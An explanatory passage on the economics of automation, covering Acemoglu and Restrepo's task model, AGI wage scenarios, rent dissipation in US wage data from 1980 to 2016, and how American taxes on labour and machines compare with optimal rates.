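The labour share stays constant in the first case only because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 in this formula. With any other value, multiplying capital or labour changes the relative cost of tasks and shifts the labour share somewhat. Acemoglu and Restrepo think these shifts are small, because estimates of the elasticity are a little below 1. Automation lowers the labour share of the industry that adopts it whatever the elasticity.

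### So-so automation

In the worked example, automating 50 per cent of tasks instead of 40 cuts labour's share of income by a sixth, however productive the machines are. Output must then rise by a fifth to keep the wage unchanged. Whether it does depends on how much firms save on each newly automated task.

The next table repeats the same step for economies with different amounts of capital per worker. The second column gives the saving on the first task that firms automate. This saving is larger where capital is plentiful, because capital is cheaper to use there.

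| Capital per worker | Saving on the first task | Change in output | Change in wage, capital fixed | Change in wage after capital grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | +2% | −15% | +8% |
| 2 | 67% | +9% | −9% | +25% |
| 5 | 87% | +20% | about 0 | +50% |
| 10 | 93% | +28% | +7% | +72% |

In the top row, the saving shrinks as automation proceeds and reaches zero at the last task. Firms have automated a tenth of the work, and output has risen by 2 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines like these, which displace workers but cut costs only slightly. Their example is automated customer service, which took over the work of human agents and which most people consider poor. They suspect that several uses of artificial intelligence, in tasks that are still hard for machines, are also so-so technologies.

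In the model, with capital fixed, mediocre machines are worse for wages than the brilliant ones people tend to worry about. They displace just as many workers but raise productivity much less, so they do less to offset the lost demand for labour.

The calculus behind the table is short. If *w* is the wage and *r* the return on capital, a small increase in *J* raises output at the rate ln(*w*/*r*) and lowers labour's share of income at the rate 1/(1 − *J*). The wage rises only if

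ln(*w*/*r*) > 1/(1 − *J*)

When machines do 40 per cent of tasks, further automation raises pay only if a worker costs at least 5.3 times as much as a machine for the same task. When machines do 80 per cent, the worker has to cost about 148 times as much. The exact thresholds are specific to this formula and would change with the elasticity, but more generally, the fewer tasks people have left, the bigger the saving has to be for automation to raise pay.

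Automating a task saves firms more when wages are high, and Acemoglu and Restrepo use this to explain some differences between countries. Automation seems to have been better for workers in the ageing economies of Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States. They interpret Habakkuk's account of nineteenth-century America in the same way, arguing that wages kept rising because each machine saved firms a lot.

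### When capital catches up

In the main example, when machines take over more tasks while capital is fixed at 2, the return on capital rises from 0.52 to 0.71 because the same capital is used for more tasks. The higher return soon attracts investment, and each new machine lowers the return again. If investment continues until the return is back at 0.52, capital grows to about 3.74, output is 3.87, and the wage is 1.93, about 25 per cent above its starting level.

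The wage must end up higher, because the return on each machine is back where it began and, as in the competitive benchmark, workers receive everything left after paying for machines. So even the so-so automation in the table's top row eventually raises pay by 8 per cent.

The labour share does not recover, though. Output has risen 49 per cent but the wage only 25 per cent, so workers still receive half of income instead of 60 per cent.

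There are good reasons to be cautious about the eventual wage gain in this example. The extra capital equals 87 per cent of the original stock, and building it takes years, during which pay is lower. The example also leaves out land and other fixed resources, whose owners would take part of the gain. It has only one kind of worker, so it cannot show some groups losing while the average wage rises.

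### New tasks

The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear in which people do better than machines. In the earlier economy with two units of capital, machines do half of all tasks and the wage is 1.41. Suppose new tasks replace a tenth of the tasks, all previously done by machines, and people are four times as productive in the new tasks as in the old ones. The machines' share of tasks returns to 40 per cent and the labour share to 60 per cent. The wage rises 26 per cent, although output rises only 5 per cent.

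Here a modest gain in output comes with a large gain in pay because workers receive a larger share of the total, which is close to the reverse of so-so automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that new tasks of this kind always raise labour demand, because the productivity and reinstatement effects both increase it.

New tasks are easy to find in historical records. Railways replaced the stagecoach, but they needed conductors, engineers, repairmen and back-office staff. In the United States, "management analyst" was a new job title in 1980 and "radiology technician" in 1990. In 2000, about 70 per cent of American software developers had new job titles.

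Workers can also benefit from new tasks in an industry other than the one that automated. Between about 1850 and 1870, horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread across American farms, and labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Factories were growing at the same time and paid out a larger share of their income in wages than farms did, so the shift from farms to factories raised the demand for labour, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call a composition effect. Labour's share of industrial income also rose, from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890, which they take as a sign of new kinds of factory and office work. They estimate that displacement has been faster and reinstatement weaker in recent decades than in the post-war years.

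### When inventors choose

The explanation so far has taken the arrival of new machines and new tasks as given. In the full 2018 model, researchers choose to work on whichever is more profitable. Expensive labour makes them more likely to develop machines, as it did the inventors of the harvester, while cheap labour makes them more likely to develop new tasks.

This slows further automation. In the worked example, a worker costs three times as much as a machine for the same task before the change, and twice as much afterwards, with capital still fixed. Automating the next task therefore saves half its cost instead of two thirds. Meanwhile, a new task in which people are 2.5 times as productive, which would have lost money at the old prices, is now profitable. Researchers therefore move from automation towards new tasks.

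The argument is weaker once capital has grown, because the wage is 25 per cent higher and the return on capital is unchanged. A worker then costs 3.7 times as much as a machine, more than at the start, so automation encourages more automation. Zeira's *Machines as Engines of Growth* describes such a loop, in which high wages encourage firms to use machines and the machines raise wages further.

Acemoglu and Restrepo restore the brake on automation by assuming that people are more productive in the tasks that machines reach later. Whether firms automate the next task depends on the wage divided by how much a worker produces in that task. If the wage rises by 25 per cent but people are 40 per cent more productive in the next task than in the last one automated, labour for the next task costs 11 per cent less per unit than labour for the last one did before the wage rise. The strength of the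 brake depends on how steeply people's productivity rises from task to task, compared with how cheap machines become.

If it rises steeply enough, the economy settles on a balanced growth path, where automation and the creation of new tasks advance at the same speed. Machines keep taking over existing tasks and people keep moving to newer ones, while wages grow as fast as output and the labour share stays constant. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this is a fair description of Britain and the United States over the past two centuries. Unlike older models of directed technology, their model does not require an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1 to keep growth balanced.

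### Why the old labour share may not come back

In the model, whether the labour share recovers after a surge in automation depends on what caused the surge. If researchers simply had a run of luck with automation, the model's brake on automation brings the labour share back to its old level. If automation has become permanently easier to invent than new tasks, the brake still works but takes effect later, and the economy settles on a different balanced path with a lower labour share and lower employment.

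According to a 2018 research brief on the model, published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the permanent change is the more plausible explanation of why wages have stagnated. If that is right, it would be a mistake to wait for the labour share to return to its old level.

The labour share can recover while wage inequality among workers grows. In a version of the model with skilled and unskilled workers, machines take over unskilled workers' tasks while new tasks go first to skilled workers, so both automation and new tasks widen inequality. Unskilled workers catch up only as the new tasks become standardised and easier to learn. According to the brief, schools may also fail to teach the skills the new work requires, which would delay the recovery in demand for labour. If wages exceed workers' opportunity cost, even the balanced path can involve more automation than would maximise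 welfare.

### Full automation

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which early twentieth-century machines had made redundant. Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that people, unlike horses, have an advantage in new and more complex tasks. But in their model, machines still end up doing every task if capital stays cheap enough relative to wages in the long run.

The worked example suggests why. A new task replaces one that a machine was doing, so it is profitable only if people's productivity advantage over machines in that task is larger than the cost of a worker relative to a machine. If a worker costs three times as much as a machine, a fourfold advantage is enough, but if a worker costs 50 times as much, hardly any new task is profitable. Researchers then stop looking for new tasks, and automation continues until no tasks are left for people.

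Nakamura and Zeira are more optimistic. They assume that firms adopt every new task and every new machine. Machines are only worth adopting if wages stay high, which requires new tasks to arrive faster than automation removes old ones. Automation then displaces a smaller fraction of workers each year, and the unemployment it causes shrinks towards zero. Their argument is vulnerable because it also assumes that the labour share will not fall to zero. They defend this by pointing out that the share has averaged around two thirds across countries and over time, but they call it an assumption about the future, and anyone who expects machines to do everything would reject it.

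### When machines can do nearly every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. They doubt that new tasks are really new. For example, "prompt engineering", or writing instructions for an AI system, consists of deciding what output one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before the job existed. On this view, innovation recombines a fixed set of small mental operations into new jobs, so machines that can do all the operations can also do the new jobs.

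This is the main disagreement with Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose argument depends on people being better than machines at new tasks. Neither model resolves this disagreement.

Korinek and Suh find that, with capital fixed, wages rise and then fall as automation spreads. The same happens in the worked economy with two units of capital. The wage is 1.00 when no tasks are automated, peaks at about 1.59 when machines do 32 per cent of tasks, falls to 1.41 at 50 per cent, and returns to 1.00 at two thirds. By then a worker and a machine cost the same, so firms gain nothing from automating further. Workers and machines have become interchangeable, and output equals the amount of capital plus the amount of labour.

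Automation can raise wages for a long time and then cut them suddenly, with little warning. Korinek and Suh assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so a shortage in one limits what the rest can add to output. In one of their cases, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent before machines do 91 per cent.

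Growth in capital can postpone or prevent the fall, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and the outcome depends on the hardest ones:

- If there is no limit to how hard human tasks can be, and enough of them are very hard, wages can rise forever.
- If there is no limit but the very hard tasks are few, wages eventually collapse.
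- If the human brain sets a limit, machines reach it in finite time, and wages collapse however much people save.

They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks unautomated. Wages collapse, then recover once capital has grown enough to make labour scarce again. Societies could keep labour scarce by reserving some work, such as that of priests and judges, for people. Slower automation could also bring workers large gains, but society would forgo a growing fraction of output.

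Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes AGI exists and asks what happens to wages as computing power grows. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and food is bottleneck work, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

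People still earn a wage in this economy because computing power is scarce. If the computing needed to replace an hour of somebody's work could produce 40 dollars of output elsewhere, that person can earn at most 40 dollars for the hour, because firms would use the machine if the wage were higher. This ceiling does not rise as computing grows, so the wage levels off while output keeps increasing. If human work is worth one unit of computing, labour gets half of all income when machines supply one unit and 1 per cent when they supply 99, at the same wage.

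To support the conclusion, Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, while the economy's computers could one day perform 10^54. The combined capacity of all human brains would then be negligible. But he puts computers' current capacity at 10^21, and eight billion brains at the lower figure come to nearly 10^26. By this measure, computing capacity must grow almost a hundred-thousand-fold to match that of human brains, so the labour share could take a long time to vanish.

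Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it, which seems to contradict the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh. In the proof, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they used to, and earn their old wages. If the economy is efficient, their wages outside the zone therefore cannot be lower.

The two results are consistent because their baselines differ. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power. In the worked example, the wage in that economy is 1.00, and the wage under AGI ends up no lower. Korinek and Suh measure the collapse from the peak wage, and the fall from 1.59 to 1.00 is a loss of 37 per cent. Today's workers already use many machines, so the peak may be the better guide to what they could lose.

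The zone also needs land, energy and materials, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo admits that the proof fails if these are scarce, but he expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help to expand their supply. In Korinek and Suh's version with a resource that can't be reproduced, however, growth stalls and wages collapse.

In Restrepo's model, how workers fare during the transition to automation depends on whether computing power or software is scarce. If the software exists but computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only when they have enough computers to spare. Total wages then rise throughout the transition, and workers leave each automated task gradually. If computing power is plentiful but the software is still missing, firms automate each task as soon as the software for it exists. Workers whose skills the machines still lack can earn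 a large premium in the meantime, but they lose it suddenly when the last task that needs those skills is automated.

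## Wages above what workers could earn elsewhere

The last workers in Restrepo's transition earn a premium because their skills are scarce, but many workers today earn one for other reasons. A firm may pay 20 dollars an hour to a worker who could earn only 14 dollars elsewhere. The 6-dollar difference is a worker rent, and it may lead the firm to buy a machine that costs more per hour than the worker could earn elsewhere.

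Extra pay for rare skill is not a rent, because other employers would pay for the skill too. Extra pay for dangerous work is not a rent either, because it compensates workers for the danger.

### Why some jobs pay rents

Some firms pay more than the going rate because they cannot monitor every worker. Economists call this an efficiency wage, and Acemoglu and Restrepo include a simple version in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*. Suppose a warehouse worker could always get an ordinary job at 14 dollars an hour. The worker can make an extra 6 dollars an hour on the side by neglecting the warehouse job, but managers catch half of those who try it. If the warehouse pays 20 dollars, a shirker has an even chance of making 26 dollars or being fired and ending up in a 14-dollar job. That averages 20 dollars, the same as an honest worker earns, so the firm has to pay at least 20 dollars to keep people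 honest. If managers caught three quarters of shirkers, 16 dollars would be enough.

Bargaining can also produce rents. Suppose a firm must spend 6 dollars per hour of work to set up a job before it hires anyone. The worker produces 26 dollars an hour and could earn 14 elsewhere, so once the job exists, the two sides have 12 dollars to divide. If they split it evenly, the wage is 20 dollars, and the firm's 6-dollar share just covers the set-up cost.

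National union contracts, licensing boards and norms about fair pay can keep wages above what workers could earn elsewhere. In each case, more people want these jobs than can get them.

Economists have several reasons to think rents are common. Workers who are laid off often earn less in their next job, similar workers earn different amounts in different industries, and union members and licence holders earn more than comparable workers.

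### When the firm saves and society loses

Suppose a robot can do an hour of the warehouse worker's job for 17 dollars, when the worker's wage is 20 dollars. The firm buys the robot and gains 3 dollars. The worker moves to an ordinary job, produces 14 dollars' worth of output there, and loses 6 dollars in wages. Total output, net of the machine's cost, falls by 3 dollars, because the robot uses 17 dollars' worth of resources to free an hour of labor that produces only 14 dollars' worth elsewhere.

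The firm's choice is bad for society only when the machine costs between 14 and 20 dollars. At 12 dollars, society gains from the machine even though the worker still loses 6 dollars. At 22 dollars, the firm keeps the worker, which is also best for society.

Acemoglu and Restrepo state the condition for any task. Automation is inefficient when

*w* × *m* > *c* > *w* × *n*

where *w* is the wage that a group of workers earns in jobs without rents, *m* is the multiple of it that this task pays, and *n* is the average multiple across all the jobs the group does. The machine's cost, *c*, is for as much work as one person does in an hour. In the warehouse example *w* is 14, *m* is 1.43 and *n* is 1, because no other job pays a rent. If some other jobs did pay rents, the displaced worker might land one of them, so *n* would be higher and fewer machines would be wasteful.

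The argument goes back to *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), in which Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it to inventors as well as firms. Jagdish Bhagwati had shown more generally in 1968 that growth can make an economy worse off if its prices are already distorted.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that losing high-rent jobs makes the economy less efficient, even though rents are themselves a distortion. A firm that must pay 20 dollars an hour stops hiring when the last hour of work brings in 20 dollars, whereas other employers keep hiring until it brings in 14. There are therefore too few high-rent jobs to begin with. Moving an hour of work into one would add 6 dollars to output, but the robot moves workers out of them. Lowering the wage to 14 dollars would remove the distortion, while the robot leaves it in place for the workers who remain.

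Improving the machines that already do a task, or the tools workers use, does not cause this problem because nobody has to leave a job that pays more than they could earn elsewhere.

### Firms automate the best-paid jobs first

Suppose engineers develop a machine that can do either of two jobs for 17 dollars an hour. One job pays 20 dollars and the other pays 14. Firms will automate only the 20-dollar job, although the machine does both equally well. Acemoglu and Restrepo prove that this holds generally when the new technology is neutral, meaning that the jobs it can do are no more likely than others to pay rents. They call the resulting loss of rents rent dissipation.

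Rent dissipation adds a third term to the displacement and productivity effects. If displaced workers cannot take over other groups' tasks, the change in a group's average wage is roughly

(output growth − *d*)/λ − *r* × *d*

where *d* is the share of the group's tasks that machines take over, λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and *r* is how much more the automated jobs paid than the group's average job. With λ at 0.5 and *r* at 35 per cent, a group that loses 10 per cent of its tasks loses 20 per cent of its pay through displacement and another 3.5 per cent through lost rents, before any gain from higher output.

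In practice, displaced workers compete for other people's tasks, which spreads much of the displacement loss to other groups. The loss of rents does not spread this way, so the exposed group bears all of it.

Rent dissipation also narrows pay gaps within the group. For example, ten workers with the same education, age and background might include five who earn 14 dollars, four who earn 20, and one who earns 24 in a job no machine can do. If robots replace two of the workers earning 20 dollars, and those two move to 14-dollar jobs, the sixth and seventh lowest wages in the group fall from 20 dollars to 14 and the rest stay the same. A graph of wage changes from the lowest-paid to the highest-paid is therefore U-shaped, a pattern economists can look for in real wage data.

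### Employers who hold wages down

Excessive automation can also happen where workers are underpaid. Monopsony is an employer's power to hold wages down because its workers cannot easily go elsewhere. Suppose a plant pays ten workers 14 dollars an hour each. To attract an eleventh, it has to offer 14.50 and raise the other ten to the same wage. The eleventh worker therefore costs the plant 19.50 dollars an hour, 14.50 in wages and 5 in rises for the others. A machine that does the same work for 17 dollars an hour saves the plant 2.50, but it uses resources worth 2.50 more than the worker's time.

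Acemoglu and Restrepo make this point in a footnote, comparing monopsony to a tax on hiring, but their estimates do not include monopsony. Actual taxes on wages create a similar gap between what a firm pays and what the worker's time is worth.

Monopsony and rents call for different remedies. At the plant, which has monopsony power, a minimum wage of $14.50 would make the eleventh worker cheaper than the machine, because the plant would have to pay everyone $14.50 whether or not it hired that worker. In the warehouse, where workers earn rents, a higher minimum wage could only make the robot more attractive.

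### American wages from 1980 to 2016

To look for rent dissipation, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They estimated how much robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery had reduced the labour share in each of 49 industries. They then assigned the lost tasks to the groups that did the routine work in those industries in 1980. People with postgraduate degrees had lost few tasks, while groups in the middle and lower middle of the wage range had lost 15 to 20 per cent of theirs.

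Each extra 10 percentage points of tasks that a group of workers lost was associated with a fall of about 20 per cent in its pay relative to other groups, after adjusting for education, gender and industry.

The losses within groups form the predicted U shape. For each extra 10 points of lost tasks, wages fell by about 16 per cent in the bottom 40 per cent of a group and by 25 to 30 per cent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the 99th percentile they fell about as much as at the bottom. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat the loss at the 30th percentile as the fall in the ordinary wage and any further loss higher up as lost rents. On this basis, the automated jobs had paid 37 per cent more than workers could have earned elsewhere.

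They checked this by tracking which jobs people moved out of, using three signs that a job pays a rent:

- The job pays more than similar people earn in other industries and occupations.
- People who lose the job in a layoff earn much less in their next one.
- People rarely quit, either for another job or into unemployment.

| How rents are measured | Rent in automated jobs | After adjusting for job quality |
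|---|---|---|
| Extra wage losses above the 30th percentile | 37% | 28% |
| Pay gaps between industries and occupations | 39% | 37% |
| Pay lost after a layoff | 20% | 19% |
| Quits to another job | 28% | |
| Quits into unemployment | 45% | |

Acemoglu and Restrepo choose 35 per cent, which is also their estimate from fitting the whole model at once. That estimate has a standard error of 12 points, so the data are compatible with values from about 12 to 59 per cent.

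Industries that paid more than others for similar workers also automated more. Where pay was 10 per cent higher, the labour share fell by about 5.6 per cent more between 1987 and 2016. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of groups because it covers only 49 industries, but it supports the idea that firms aim automation at well-paid jobs.

### From lost rents to lost productivity

According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, automation accounts for 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980. Ordinary displacement accounts for 42 of those percentage points and lost rents for the other 10. *Study*, an MIT News article about the research (Dizikes 2026), attributes a fifth of the overall growth in inequality to lost rents, but 10 points is about a fifth of automation's contribution and a tenth of the total.

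The overall figure is close to earlier estimates, and the differences are too small to change the conclusion. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, attributed 50 to 70 per cent of changes in the wage structure to automation, using a model without rents. Slides they presented in July 2023 gave 60 per cent, with 16 per cent due to lost rents.

Rents matter more for the level of pay. Without them, automation would have lowered the real wages of men without a college degree by 2.4 per cent. With them, the estimated fall is 8 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent in the data. Including rents also reduces the estimated gain in the average wage from 4.5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

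The most striking result concerns productivity. Cheaper production should have raised it by 3 per cent over the 36 years, but moving workers into jobs where they produced less cancelled most of the gain. The size of the loss depends on the rent in the automated jobs:

| Rent in automated jobs | Gain from cheaper production | Loss from moving workers | Net change in productivity | Change in average wage |
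|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0% | 1.7% | +1.3% | +1.9% |
| 35% | 3.0% | 2.7% | +0.3% | +0.5% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 3.5% | −0.5% | −0.7% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo summarise the first two rows as showing that lost rents offset 60 to 90 per cent of the gains. The third row, in which automation lowers productivity, is also within the margin of error. American productivity rose by at least 30 per cent over the period, so on these estimates almost all of the rise came from other technology, such as better tools and new tasks.

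These figures depend heavily on the assumed savings from automation. If automated jobs paid 35 per cent more than workers could earn elsewhere, about 26 cents of each dollar in wages was rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automation saved about 30 cents on the dollar, so society gained only about 4 cents. If the saving was 40 cents, lost rents would offset about two thirds of the gain, and if it was 20 cents, automation would have reduced productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo take the 30 per cent figure from studies of industrial robots and apply it to every kind of automation, including office software, because they have no detailed cost data for the rest.

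The evidence that automation took well-paid jobs is much stronger than the evidence that it was wasteful. The warehouse worker loses the same 6-dollar rent whether the robot costs 12 dollars an hour or 17, but at 12 dollars society is 2 dollars better off. Showing that firms automated too much requires knowing what the machines cost, which can't be learned from the wage data.

Several other assumptions matter too:

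- Only routine tasks were automated, and within an industry every group lost its routine tasks at the same rate.
- Rents in automated jobs were the same 35 per cent above average in every industry.
- The formulas are accurate for small changes, although some groups lost up to a fifth of their tasks.
- Everybody who lost a job found another one. If some displaced workers stayed unemployed, the true loss would be larger.

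### Do high wages really measure rents?

A high wage may reflect a worker's ability. If car plants pay more only because they hire better workers, the extra pay is not a rent, and the pay-gap measure is too high. The layoff measure deals with this by comparing the same person's pay before and after losing a job. It still shows a rent, but one of 20 per cent instead of 39, so ability may well explain part of the gap. Acemoglu and Restrepo also show that differences in ability would not remove the U shape, as long as automation does not change how workers rank within their group.

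High pay may also make up for unpleasant work. If the warehouse is dangerous and workers need an extra 6 dollars to put up with it, the true cost of their time there is 20 dollars, and society gains if a robot does the work for 17. To test this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a 1977 survey that asked workers about their hours, safety, comfort and satisfaction. Adjusting for the answers lowers the estimated rents only a little in most cases. The survey is crude, since it scores whole industries and gives a foundry worker the same score as the foundry's accountant. The quit data are more convincing, because workers rarely left the jobs that firms went on to automate, and people have little reason to hold on to a job whose extra pay only makes up for its dangers.

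The warehouse pays an efficiency wage of 20 dollars because people would do less work for 14, but the robot at 17 is still wasteful, since the worker could produce only 14 dollars' worth elsewhere. The waste is smaller if honest work is tiring. If 2 of the 6 extra dollars make up for the strain, the worker's time costs 16 dollars and the robot wastes 1 dollar instead of 3. Acemoglu and Restrepo also assume that no other contract solves the problem of shirking. If workers could leave a deposit that they lost if caught shirking, the firm could pay 14 dollars and would have no reason to buy the robot.

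The most serious theoretical objection is that bargaining could prevent wasteful automation. Suppose a union negotiates over jobs as well as pay, and the firm threatens to buy the 17-dollar robot. Both sides would do better by cutting the wage from 20 dollars to 16, since the firm would save 4 dollars instead of 3 and the worker would earn 16 dollars instead of 14. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that this kind of bargaining is an exception, but reply that their argument needs only that wages do not adjust fully. That seems reasonable where a national contract or a licensing rule sets pay. They also point out that their estimates of rents are similar whether they measure them from wages or from the jobs people left, which suggests that workers lost rents by losing jobs rather than by taking pay cuts.

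That reply is only partly convincing, because a union that bargained over jobs would still let the firm automate when the machine cost less than 14 dollars. Workers would then leave high-rent jobs for good reasons. It would help to know how often unions and firms negotiate over staffing. Byambasuren (2025) found patterns in Germany that fit a model in which unions bargain over pay while employers decide whom to employ. The distortion remains under that kind of bargaining.

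### Rents that shrink over time

The same German study casts doubt on the assumption that rents stay fixed. Byambasuren found that exposure to robots increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany where unions were weak. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model leaves out the possibility that an employer uses the threat of a robot to hold down pay. The worker then keeps the job but loses income to the employer, and the lower wage reduces the employer's incentive to install the robot.

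Automation may weaken unions. *Unions and robots* argues that machines raise the productivity of skilled workers, who then have less to gain from unions that narrow pay gaps. As skilled workers lose interest, the union loses bargaining power. American unions have declined, whatever the cause. According to Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism*, membership peaked at nearly 35 per cent of workers in 1945, and unions now cover 10 per cent of all workers and 5.9 per cent of those in the private sector.

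Acemoglu and Restrepo's results suggest that rent dissipation has faded. Depending on the measure, 60 to 80 per cent of it happened between 1980 and 1990. For 1990 to 2016, the estimate from wages within groups is 7 per cent with a standard error of 11, which is indistinguishable from zero, although the measures based on job moves still show some loss. They think firms automated the highest-rent jobs first and later moved to those with smaller rents, but they call the evidence suggestive, not conclusive. If they are right, the large losses of the 1980s are a poor guide to the losses automation causes now.

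In the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer (2024) blame employers' power for weak wages. They argue that the decline of unions and the falling value of the minimum wage held down pay in the 1980s, and that technology had little to do with it. The Economic Policy Institute also argues that claims of a technology-driven rise in inequality from the 1980s to the mid-2000s have not held up.

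Acemoglu and Restrepo still find the U shape after adjusting for the minimum wage and for falling union membership in each industry. Their pay-gap measure also holds each job's premium at its 1980 level and counts only moves between jobs, so a pay cut accepted by a weaker union could not produce the result on its own. But weaker unions may have made it easier for firms to replace union members with machines, in which case both explanations are partly right and are hard to separate in the data.

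## Taxes on workers and on machines

A worker rent makes an hour of labour cost the firm more than the worker's time is worth elsewhere. Taxes create a similar gap even in jobs that pay no rent. When a bakery spends 100 dollars to employ a bread packer, the government takes part of it and the packer gets the rest. When the bakery buys a packing robot, the government usually takes much less and may cover part of the cost.

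### Measuring the two taxes

The effective tax rate on labour is the fraction of an employer's spending on a worker that does not reach the worker. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, add up three losses. Suppose the bakery spends 100 dollars on a worker, 90 in wages and 10 in benefits such as health insurance. Payroll taxes take 15.3 per cent of the wages, or 13.77 dollars, and income tax takes about 10 per cent, or 9 dollars. Workers value a dollar of benefits at about 65 cents, so another 3.50 dollars of the spending on benefits is lost. The effective tax rate is the sum of these losses, about 26 per cent.

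A tax on capital falls on the return that an investment earns. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) defines the effective rate as

(ρ − *s*)/ρ

where *s* is the return that savers want after tax and ρ is the return that the machine must earn before tax to provide it.

The rate depends on what the firm may deduct from its taxable profit, and when. Suppose the robot costs 100,000 dollars and loses 15 per cent of its value each year, and savers want a return of 5 per cent. A year's use of the robot then costs society 20,000 dollars, made up of 15,000 in wear and 5,000 for the savers. The next table shows what the same year's use costs the bakery when the tax on profits is 21 per cent, leaving out any tax the savers pay.

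| How the bakery pays for the robot | Return the robot must earn | Effective tax rate | Cost to the bakery per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' money, deducting the wear as it happens | 6.33% | 21% | $21,330 |
| Owners' money, deducting the whole price at once | 5.00% | 0% | $20,000 |
| Borrowed money, deducting the whole price at once and the interest | 3.95% | −27% | $18,950 |

Expensing, which means deducting the full price at once, cancels the tax. The bakery saves 21,000 dollars in tax when it buys the robot, so it pays only 79 per cent of the price. It later keeps 79 per cent of what the robot earns, so its rate of return is the same as if there were no tax. If the bakery also borrows the money and deducts the interest, a 5 per cent loan costs it only 3.95 per cent, and the tax becomes a subsidy.

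Now suppose the bakery spends 24,000 dollars a year on a part-time packer. At an effective tax rate of 25 per cent, the packer gets 18,000 dollars in pay and benefits and would not do the job for less. Without taxes, the bakery would keep the packer, who would cost 18,000 dollars against 20,000 for the robot. With taxes, it buys the robot, because the packer costs 24,000 dollars and the robot costs 18,950.

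Whether society loses depends on what the packer does next. If the packer stops working, society has spent 20,000 dollars to free time worth 18,000. The bakery gains 5,050 dollars and the government loses 7,050, mostly in tax that the packer no longer pays. But if the packer moves to another firm that also pays 24,000 dollars, because the work there is worth that much, society gains 4,000. A tax on labour therefore causes excessive automation only to the extent that people end up working less. With worker rents, by contrast, society can lose even if the displaced worker finds another job straight away.

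### What the American rates are

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate the effective tax rate on American labour at 25.5 per cent, and it has barely changed for decades. Many people also lose benefits when they earn more, which works like a further tax. Including this loss raises the rate by about 8 points, to 33.5 per cent.

To estimate the tax on capital, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the return firms need on equipment, software and buildings. They did this separately for ordinary corporations and for businesses whose owners pay the tax themselves, and for investment financed by debt and by shareholders' money. They then averaged the results, weighting each by its share of investment. They used the taxes corporations actually pay, which in 2018 came to 17.5 per cent of profits, while the official rate was 21 per cent.

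The effective tax rate on equipment and software was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the tax reform of 2017. About half of the fall comes from bonus depreciation, which lets firms deduct an extra share of a machine's price in the first year. Congress set the bonus at 30 per cent in 2002 and at 50 per cent for much of the time after that, and the 2017 reform raised it to 100 per cent. Buildings did not qualify for most of these deductions, so firms now pay a higher tax rate on a warehouse than on the robots inside it.

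### What the rates should be

Acemoglu and colleagues then ask which pair of tax rates would raise the same revenue at the least cost to welfare, which they measure by the wellbeing of a typical household. The standard answer is to tax lightly whatever shrinks most when taxed. Their formulas can be written as

*t*ₖ/(1 − *t*ₖ) = *M*/*e*ₖ

*t*ₗ/(1 − *t*ₗ) = *M*/*e*ₗ − (1 − *M*) × *g*

where *t*ₖ and *t*ₗ are the tax rates on capital and labour, and *M* is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the government's need for money. The elasticities *e*ₖ and *e*ₗ measure how much more people save or work when they keep 1 per cent more of the reward. The last term, *g*, is the gap that worker rents create before any tax. They set it at 15 per cent, from studies of how much people permanently lose when they lose a job.

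"Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) uses supply elasticities of 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labour. *M*, which reflects the government's need for revenue, is about 0.24, which gives an optimal tax of 26.65 per cent on capital and 18.22 per cent on labour. The American system of the 2010s taxed capital at 10 per cent and labour at 25.5 per cent. Most of the difference between the two optimal rates comes from *g*, the gap between the wage and the value of what workers give up by working. If *g* were zero and *M* stayed the same, the optimal rate on labour would be about 25 per cent, almost the same as on capital.

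The next table compares several reforms with the tax system of the 2010s. The automation tax is an extra charge on capital used in tasks where people still have an advantage. At a rate of 10.15 per cent, for example, firms automate a task only if the machine cuts the cost of the task by more than 10.15 per cent.

| Reform | Employment | Labour share (from 56%) | Welfare, as a share of consumption |
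|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal taxes on both | +4.02% | +0.78 points | +0.38% |
| Automation tax of 10.15% alone | +1.14% | +1.93 points | +0.09% |
| Automation tax of 12.90%, capital tax cut to 8.39% | +1.59% | +2.44 points | +0.14% |
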